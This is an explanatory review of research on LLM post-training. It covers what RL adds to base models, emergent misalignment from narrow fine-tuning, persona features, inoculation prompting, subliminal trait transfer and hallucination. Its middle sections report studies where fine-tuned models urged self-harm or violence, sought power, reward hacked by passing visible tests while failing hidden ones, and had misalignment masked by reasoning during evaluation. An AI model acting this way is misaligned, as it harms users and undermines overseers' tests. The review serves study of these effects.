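In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and others at Nvidia argued that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They ran RL for more than 2,000 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. They penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy, but periodically replaced that copy with the latest version so that the model could gradually move far from its starting point. The trained model did better over a wide range of k, the number of attempts allowed per problem, and solved some tasks where the original failed every attempt. Gains at large k were biggest where the original model was weakest. The starting model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment measures what RL added to that training as well as to pretraining.

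*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, reports a similar result for a model that searches documents. The researchers started with GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model that was already post-trained, and gave it a search tool. One task was to write reports on biomedical questions, and the researchers scored each report by how many of the required facts it contained. After three rounds of RL, the better of two reports from the trained model scored higher on average than the best of sixteen from the starting model.

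The researchers also tracked questions with a single right answer. The trained model solved at least once 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, although the researchers had left such questions out of training. But 16 attempts are too few to show that the starting model could not answer a question. A model with a 2% chance of answering a question correctly will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time. Without any training, it would still have a 28% chance of solving the question at least once in another 16 attempts. Some of the 37.2% may therefore reflect chance.

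The reports are better evidence of improvement, but part of that improvement may come from better searching. On another search task, later versions of KARL retrieved 37% more distinct documents than the starting model. In that case, RL taught the model how to search, and the model got the information from the documents in its context.

### Two attempts to dissolve the dispute

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that researchers have been asking the wrong question about RL and should ask whether training changes a model's "accessible support", which is similar to effective support but also accounts for search. They contrast elicitation with "creation", which makes new behaviours accessible. Both RL and supervised fine-tuning can elicit or create capabilities, depending on where the answers used in training come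 from.

One theory borrows the idea of free energy from physics. A trained model balances two quantities, the "energy" of its answers, which is low for answers that the examples or rewards favour, and its distance from the starting model. Minimising the total gives the same reweighting formula as RL with a KL penalty. It describes the model's possible answers as a landscape. Common behaviours lie in basins and appear in ordinary sampling. Rare behaviours lie in tails and appear only after many samples, but training can make them common. Other behaviours lie behind barriers, because reaching them takes a series of unlikely intermediate steps. To cross a barrier, a system may need to save promising partial solutions, reward useful steps or get new information from a tool. The last region, called unsupported, contains behaviours with no probability at all and is best read as a limit that real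 models only approach.

This explains how a system that includes RL can produce something new even when the reward only reweights answers. But the boundary between tails and barriers depends on the sampling budget. Li and Liu also offer no experiments and no single way to measure accessible support.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements to make before RL begins. Full-solution support is how often the model already solves the complete problem within a realistic number of attempts. Primitive coverage is how reliably it can carry out each necessary step when told which step to take. If both are high, RL should amplify existing solutions. If the model knows the steps but rarely completes the solution, the problem is "composition-limited". If it lacks some steps as well, the problem is "acquisition-limited", and the model probably needs more teaching before RL can help.

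Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 9 wrapping round to 2. Applying F and then G to 41527 gives 15274 and then 45274. Each problem chained two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then the same RL. The table shows their single-attempt accuracy before and after RL.

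| Supervised training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 chains | 0.3% → 17% | 0.1% → 23% | 0.5% → 40% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 chains | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, then 300 chains | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

The two Qwen models learned F and G almost perfectly, but RL could not teach them to combine the operations because the models never produced a complete solution to reward. After 100 example chains, the models succeeded occasionally, and RL then improved them substantially. RL also raised both models' pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, so it did more than make them reliable on problems they could already solve within 64 attempts.

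Gemma improved without any example chains, although it had failed all 64 attempts at each of the 150 test problems. Qu checked the training problems and found that, before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were apparently enough to start the learning. Measuring support only on test problems can therefore mislead, since RL depends on what the model can solve in training. This may also help to reconcile Yuan and colleagues with *Select and Improve*. The models in two studies can both "know the parts", but RL will work only for a model that sometimes happens to combine them.

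Primitive coverage did less well as a measure. The models that learned F and then saw 300 chains could use G within a chain but scored close to zero when Qu tested G alone, so a researcher relying on that score would have wrongly concluded that they lacked the skill. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does. So far, the evidence from small models on an artificial task supports the simpler rule that RL needs at least an occasional success but can produce large improvements from very few.

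### New proofs and old steps

Mathematics is a harder test than strings of digits. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. The proofs concern the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but with only plus signs. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it is not bounded by any polynomial in the matrix's size. In the same year, AI also disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which says that for any fixed ε > 0 and large enough n, fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

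No training corpus contained either finished argument, so the models cannot have recalled them whole, though the individual steps may have been in the training data. Whether a proof's steps are new depends partly on how finely someone divides it. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. At that level of detail, any proof consists of moves that could appear in a logic textbook. If someone instead describes the same proof as a handful of main ideas, it may include one that no mathematician had tried.

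RL can lead a model to answers the base model would almost never write, just by making familiar steps more reliable. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time when the previous steps are correct. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about seven in ten billion. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the chance becomes 13%. This fits both the selection view of the individual steps, since the base model already got them right most of the time, and the addition view of the whole proof, since it was far outside the base model's effective support.

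The calculation would be very different if 199 steps were easy and the base model found the remaining one only once in a trillion attempts. Greater reliability on the easy steps would hardly help. RL, a search program or a person would have to find the missing idea, and the finished proof would not show which of them did. A checker could also provide much of the improvement without any change to the weights. If it caught every wrong step immediately and let the model try again, the base model in the first example would need only about 222 attempted steps to complete the proof. Real search is much harder because a step can be valid without bringing the proof closer to completion.

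The two theorems might differ in whether the difficulty lay in one unlikely idea or a long series of ordinary ones. To disprove Erdős's conjecture, one unexpected construction could be enough, if for some fixed ε > 0 it gives arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances for arbitrarily large n. A proof of VP ≠ VNP has to rule out every possible short calculation. But either proof could depend on either kind of difficulty, so the statements alone don't settle which it was.

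### Measuring a particular case

To test whether RL added an answer, a researcher would start with the model from immediately before RL, since earlier fine-tuning might have supplied the answer. That model should get the same tools, documents and length limits as the RL-trained one. The number of attempts should reflect how many RL made during training, because an answer that appears once in a million samples is likely to turn up in a training run that draws ten million but very unlikely to in one that draws ten thousand. The researcher should also check the reasoning as well as the final answer. If a million independent attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below about three in a million.

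If the earlier model never succeeds, Qu's "handoff curve" can help to locate what was missing. The researcher takes a correct solution, gives the model the first t steps and measures H(t), its chance of completing the rest. The gap

H(t) − H(0)

shows how much those steps helped. For the 200-step proof with 90% reliability, H rises smoothly as the remaining proof gets shorter. For the proof with one missing idea, H stays close to zero until the researcher supplies that idea and then jumps. If the jump comes at step 140, the researcher can give both models the first 139 steps and sample step 140 many times from each, accepting any valid step that does the same job. If the earlier model finds it once in 50 attempts, RL made an available idea more reliable. If the earlier model fails in a million attempts and the RL-trained model often succeeds, RL brought that step within practical reach.

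## Why narrow training changes behaviour in unrelated situations

Training a model on one task can also change its answers to unrelated questions. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Betley and others called this effect emergent misalignment.

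The code alone does not explain the effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the same code did little to the model's other behaviour when Betley and others presented it as educational. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original result and found no misalignment after training on secure code. Training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and mathematics, also produced the effect. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on good advice about the same subjects gave no such answers.

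Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. The model had no prewritten bad answers to imitate, only a single number as the reward for each answer it gave. The researchers infer that it takes little information to specify broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

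### How large the effect is

Estimates of how often narrowly trained models give misaligned answers vary widely. Turner and others (2025) got such answers up to 40% of the time from models with as few as 14 billion parameters. Dickson (2025) trained nine open models on insecure code and found a rate of 0.68%, compared with 0.07% without that training. Some of this variation comes from measurement. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, and one evaluation in the original study had only eight questions. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in which kinds of bad behaviour they showed.

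*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to minor details of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. Wang and colleagues had found similarly quick realignment with about 120 examples of secure code, so it would be worth repeating their test with answers of matched length.

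### A character the model already had

Under the persona selection model, training examples are evidence about a character. Someone who inserts security holes into code is more likely to be malicious than a competent, ethical assistant is, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person. The same reasoning applies to harmless training. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s.

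Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on pretraining text, so that its features would reflect what the model had learned before it became an assistant. From its 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad data, and tested each by artificially increasing it. Ten of these strongly controlled misalignment. They named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" feature because it responds mainly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before any harmful answers appeared in tests.

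This is good evidence that fine-tuning acts through features the model already had, but weaker evidence that it acts through a single bad character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and increasing the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but did not increase factual errors. Different training sets also activated different mixtures of features.

Chen and others (2025) used a simpler tool, the persona vector, the kind of trait direction that Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced through pretraining. Subtracting the vector from a model's activity weakens the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Chen and others also found that how far a model moved along the vector during fine-tuning closely tracked the trait in its answers. Marks and colleagues point out that prompts move models along the same vectors, which suggests that prompting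 and training work through shared representations.

These readings are less specific than their names suggest. Kaplan measured similar trait directions in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the model's "power-seeking" reading, although the model behaved no worse. Harmful advice then added a shift about half as large.

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), Su, Zhou and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment comes more from a stable disposition the model learns than from errors in the training data. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil character, then fine-tuned two open models on the answers. These models became far more misaligned than models trained on Wang and colleagues' incorrect advice. They also kept their scores on a general-knowledge test, while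 training on the incorrect advice lowered scores.

A trait learned in one subject can carry over to others without general damage to the model. The study is less informative about insecure code, because the study's training answers already showed the malice that the tests later found. Training on incorrect advice caused almost no misalignment in these models, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding in GPT-4o. The reason is unclear because the models and training settings both differed.

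### A broad change can be easier to learn

To give bad answers only about medicine, a model has to recognise medical questions and change its behaviour only for those. If every training example is a medical question, nothing in the training rewards the model for learning that restriction. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and others (2026) argue that models learn to give bad answers in general because the training process finds that solution more easily.

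A very small adapter, a set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones fixed, shows how this could happen. Turner and others produced emergent misalignment with an adapter that changes the output of one weight matrix by

change = u (v · a)

Here a is the incoming activity, u and v are lists of numbers learned in training, and v · a is a number that sets how much of u the adapter adds. The change affects only medical answers if v responds to medical vocabulary, but it affects all answers if v responds to something present in every chat, such as the marker that opens the model's reply. Both versions could fit the training examples equally well.

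*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides some evidence for such a constant change. The researchers compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning, using the first few tokens of random web text. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the shift in activity translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments", although the text had nothing to do with finance. Removing the shift made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the shift. The researchers suspect a form of overfitting, and warn that narrowly trained models may be poor guides to what ordinary post-training does.

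This account and the character account could both be true. A broad change may be easy to learn because the model already learned to represent bad characters during pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to strengthen that representation.

### Damage to earlier safety training

Giordani (2025) describes emergent misalignment as erosion of the model's existing alignment, and Kaplan adopts this view. If post-training taught a model to behave well, further training might simply undo some of what it learned.

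Wang and colleagues tested whether narrow training causes misalignment by undoing safety training. They used a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary model. In their reinforcement learning experiments, o3-mini became more misaligned without prior safety training than with it. Loss of safety training therefore can't be the main cause. However, the models without safety training had still gone through other post-training as assistants, and bad data could have weakened the effects of that training.

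Fine-tuning on correct advice can also erode a model's refusals, but this differs from emergent misalignment. In Kaplan's tests, fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points. The rate fell by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it answered without reasoning first. Neither model became detectably more inclined to seek extra resources or influence for itself, whereas both did after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

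### Training a model to state what it disbelieves

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues propose that behaviour also changes because the model is trained to assert things it still represents as false. They fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. With mathematics answers, the share of misaligned responses to unrelated questions was 4% after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answer a higher probability.

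The researchers then trained models on false versions of 12 news events, using two sets of answers for each. One set came from a model told to assert the false version and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a description of a world where the false version was true. The researchers removed the instruction and the description before fine-tuning. The first set caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. With that set, misalignment was also higher the more strongly the model still represented the true version (a correlation of 0.96). The two sets had similar persona vector scores, so those scores would not have shown which set was riskier.

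The character account can accommodate much of this, since a person who keeps asserting what they know to be false is dishonest, and dishonesty was among the traits that increased most. The two sets of answers also differed in wording, which may have contributed. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice, which seems to conflict with the results from mathematics. But they counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and training on obviously wrong advice produced more such answers.

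### Why requesting bad behaviour limits its spread

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found a way to limit what a model learns from its training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained this way would normally answer other questions in capitalised Spanish too. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example and tested the model without that instruction, it answered in English but still often used capitals. Putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before examples of insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code.

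Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, while praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. In the earlier calculation with two authors, a malicious author is much more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code without being asked. If the user asks for it, both would write it, so the example no longer shifts the odds between them.

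Tan and colleagues explain the effect by how surprising the training text is to the model. In training, the direct push on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.05, so the model has little left to learn about using Spanish. The capitals remain surprising, so the model still learns to use them.

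In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues found that the prompts that best brought out the unwanted behaviour before training also worked best as inoculations, as the surprise explanation predicts. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against speaking Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

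Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely. Tan and colleagues found that a short prompt about the security of the model's code could still bring out broad misalignment. They also produced some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found that the "malicious, evil" prompt reduced this effect. They suggest that the model perceives malign intent in these answers, but a general shift away from what a normal assistant would say might explain the result equally well.

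### Learning a behaviour from descriptions

A model can also learn how to behave from documents that only describe the behaviour. This is called out-of-context learning because the relevant information is in the training documents and not in the prompt. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and others (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of this.

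Treutlein and others (2024) argue in *Connecting the Dots* that models can combine evidence from separate training documents to infer and describe something that none of them states. For example, a model might infer from the times on thousands of receipts that a shop never opens before ten.

In *Behavioral Couplings* (October 2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues used descriptions of invented characters to couple behaviours, so that training a model on one brings out another. They wrote 1,000 documents about each of three characters. One was Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. They mixed the documents with ordinary web text and trained two open models on them. Afterwards, the models showed neither behaviour in normal conversation. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples of only one behaviour, such as explaining science like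 a rubber duck, the models began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

Across the three characters and both models, the untrained behaviour appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to relevant questions. It never appeared without the earlier documents. In one model, training on a similar behaviour, such as explaining science like an ordinary teacher, produced the untrained behaviour at most 10% of the time.

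Linked behaviours can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After they trained the model only on the rubber-duck style, it recommended whisky in 64% of answers, although no document had linked whisky with rubber ducks. Unlearning could prevent a linked behaviour from emerging, but only if the researchers already knew which behaviour to look for.

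This is some of the most direct evidence for the character account, because the researchers decided which traits belonged together and could compare models that had and had not learned the link. However, the training documents linked traits with an explicitness seldom found in ordinary text. The instructions for the owl-loving character, for instance, required documents to state that those who preferred another animal also preferred a tree other than the acacia. The study does not show whether similar links form in large-scale pretraining.

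### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and others (2025) discovered a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) summarises their finding that a "teacher" model's preferences passed to a "student" through training data that contained no meaningful trace of them, but only when both models started from the same weights. In one case, a Qwen model trained on sequences of numbers developed a preference for cats.

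A simplified calculation shows why the shared origin could matter. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount d. On any input, their outputs then differ by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference between the outputs changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. Its overlap with the direction of the teacher is

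dᵀ(ηJᵀJd) = η |Jd|²

To a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or, at worst, leaves the distance unchanged. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore copy part of the change that gave the teacher its preference for cats, though this is not guaranteed. If the two models started from different weights, the gap between their weights is too large for the approximation to hold, and there is no reason to expect the preference to transfer.

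Subliminal learning is hard to explain by character alone. A list of numbers gives a reader no reason to think that its author loves cats. If it did, a capable model with a different origin should be able to use that evidence too. One could argue that the numbers are evidence for this particular student, because a cat-loving version of itself would be slightly more likely to write them. That argument is consistent with the Bayesian formula, but it makes the character account much less useful, because a person could no longer predict the effect by asking what sort of author would write the training data.

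The trait is detectable in the student's internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that the change fine-tuning made to the cat-loving model's activity on unrelated text translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Tan and colleagues report early signs that inoculation can limit this kind of transfer. If these hold up, some of the hidden signal must act through representations that a prompt can also influence.

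### When a new behaviour stays in one context

The character account predicts which behaviours might appear, but not how widely they will spread. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that affects its behaviour in every role. They suggest that training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so its effects spread widely, while the effects of training in a more distant role stay within that role.

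They trained 120 models, covering four behaviours under 15 system prompts in each of two small open models. One behaviour was sycophancy, and another was reward hacking, in this case writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. They then calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A behaviour that appears in 60% of answers under the training prompt and 50% under other prompts has a narrowness of 10 percentage points. Learning tended to be narrower with prompts that, before training, moved the model's internal activity further from its default. The average correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

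To test whether distance from a model's default behaviour affects how far a trained behaviour spreads, researchers trained a model with a "Playful Mentor" prompt to continue web text as it would by default, then taught it reward hacking under the same prompt. The narrowness of the hacking fell from 18.5 points to about zero. This makes it more likely that distance from the default affects spread, though the distance measure could also reflect a prompt's topic or wording.

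Zhao and colleagues also added a KL penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt. After ordinary RL on programming problems, the model hacked its reward in 42% to 55% of answers, even under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming. Inoculation prompting helped much less, leaving rates of 23% to 45%. The penalty also stopped hacking under the training prompt, where the theory might have predicted it would continue. They suggest that the penalty made hacks too rare for RL to find and reward.

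### Reasoning can hide the change

Kaplan found that a model's answers may not reveal a change in its weights. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. He then tested whether the models would decline to expand their own resources, access or influence beyond what their task needed. He asked every model each question twice to measure how much the results varied by chance. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, relative to the same model trained only on correct advice.

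| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The weights were the same in both rows. When 75% of the training data was harmful advice, a test with reasoning on would have found almost nothing wrong, even though the model's internal readings had moved most of the way to those of the model trained only on harmful advice. In another test at that level, 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide about four-fifths of the change. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a meaningless repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but less.

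Misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model did not appear to be planning something bad and then hiding it. Kaplan suggests that training on direct answers may have changed the model's direct answers more than its reasoning. This would resemble Zhao and colleagues' finding that some behaviours stay in the context where the model learned them. Reasoning may also allow earlier safety training to take effect again.

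Kaplan also put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the original model's prompt, as if the model had written them. Its answers did not become more self-interested. If examples in a prompt and in training are both evidence about a character, one might expect both to have an effect. But Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning on, which could have hidden a change here too.

### What would separate the accounts

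Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each account comes from different data, models and training methods, so nobody can properly compare the accounts. Running tests like these on a single set of models would help.

| Test | Prediction if the model selects a character | Prediction of a rival account |
|---|---|---|
| Put a meaningless marker in every harmful example, then test without it | Little change | Less spread, if the marker makes a narrow solution easier to learn |
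| Openly request wrong answers in the mathematics training | Less misalignment | Little change, if disbelief is the cause |
| Compare harmful and harmless training that weaken refusals equally | Only harmful training causes broad misalignment | Both do, if erosion is the cause |
| Train models of unrelated origin on the same examples | Similar effects | Little or no effect, if the signal depends on shared weights |

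Some evidence already exists for three of these. Tan and colleagues put a meaningless marker before examples of insecure code, but emergent misalignment still occurred. This counts only slightly against the view that broad solutions are easier, because nothing in the training gave the model a reason to use the marker. Kaplan's comparison of harmful and correct advice counts against erosion, although the two kinds of advice did not weaken refusals equally. The same harmful medical answers changed both Qwen and Llama models, so hidden signals between related models are unlikely to be the usual cause of emergent misalignment.

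The request for wrong mathematics answers would be especially informative because the model would still disbelieve the answers it gave, but a helpful person might also give wrong answers on request. Inoculation reduces misalignment from training on insecure code, which suggests that it would do so here too. If misalignment stayed high, disbelief would matter in a way that a change of character could not easily explain.

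## Whether invented facts come from pretraining or from fine-tuning

Hallucinations, or plausible false claims, are the most familiar kind of content absent from the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

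The model gave plausible wrong dates instead of declining to answer. Pretraining explains the wrong dates fairly well, but the failure to decline depends much more on what developers do after pretraining.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that pretraining leads to invented facts even if every document in the corpus is true. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of *The Shining*, which was published in 1977. No rule determines that year, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. Sums follow rules, so the argument gives no reason to expect a model to get new ones wrong.

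The argument relies on a method dating back to Alan Turing for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlisted species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus are about people whose birthday appears there only once, about 20% of the birthday statements in new text of the same kind will be about people whose birthday is not in the corpus.

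The argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she predicts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it writes with a given frequency appear, on average, with the same frequency in real text. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore be about birthdays absent from its training data. The people who write real text know those dates, but the model has to guess them. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20% will be false.

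Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because if a model could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of its likelier statements up or down, further training would make that correction. Pretraining also does little to teach models to decline to answer, since few writers begin to state someone's birthday and then admit they don't know it.

### A worked example with birthdays

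Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share whose question is answered only once in the training data. E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration.

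Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million concern people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary. Then s is 0.2, 2/E is 2/364 or about 0.005, and the term with N is about 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model will get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20.1% here, so the true minimum is close to the share of facts seen once. With only a million statements and the same share, the guaranteed minimum would be about 8%, because the term with N is much larger.

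The number of facts seen only once matters because it indicates how many other facts the corpus lacks. The model may have memorised every fact it saw once, so these need not be the ones it gets wrong. The calculation also assumes that users ask about each person as often as the corpus mentions them, and Einstein's birthday might appear there thousands of times. A user who asks only about little-known people, such as village councillors, will see a much higher error rate.

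### What the bound leaves open

The proof assumes that the training data is free of errors, that there is one way to write each fact, and that the right answers are random and independent. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when real data breaks the first two assumptions. Breaking the third can help the model, since a person's name may be a good clue to their country of birth, though it reveals little about their birthday.

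*Innovation* (2026) separates the original work's claim that a calibrated model must sometimes hallucinate from its claim that the model does so at a particular rate. Unless we assume that no unseen fact is much more probable than the rest, the original bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of possible statements it lacks. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the size of the effects varied considerably with the model and the data. The bound therefore explains why errors occur better than it predicts how many a particular model will make.

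The statistical argument also doesn't explain some common hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear repeatedly in its training data. The title of a published paper usually appears in several places, such as indexes and the researchers' own web pages, so invented references must have some other cause. The model may have too little capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn.

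The bound applies only to calibrated models, which is its most important limit. A program that answered questions from a database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very badly. Post-training can make a language model somewhat more like this program, because the training no longer has to aim at predicting text. In tests by OpenAI, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and matched it less closely afterwards. Pretraining therefore makes a base model likely to invent facts, but an assistant built from that model won't necessarily state them.

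### Training on facts the model does not know

Later training could also make the problem worse. Suppose an annotator looks up a little-known chemist and writes an accurate biography, which a developer uses as an example answer. The model has never seen these facts, so training on the biography rewards it for making specific claims that nothing in its weights supports. By 2023, several researchers suspected that this teaches models to hallucinate.

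Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on a base version of PaLM 2, a Google model. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question with 10 different prompts, each containing four sample questions with answers. For every prompt, they took one answer built from the most likely token at each step and 16 answers sampled at random. They then sorted the questions into four groups.

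| Group | When the model gave the right answer | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always, when choosing the likeliest tokens | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes, when choosing the likeliest tokens | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only in random samples | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
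| Unknown | Never | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

A question counts as "unknown" here if the model never answered it correctly in 170 attempts. After fine-tuning, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown questions in a separate test set, so the label seems mostly accurate.

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the model could reproduce every training answer, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

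Accuracy on new questions varied almost linearly with the share of the training set made up of unknown or known facts that the model had learned. It fell by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenth of the set that consisted of learned unknown facts, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth that consisted of learned known facts. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder.

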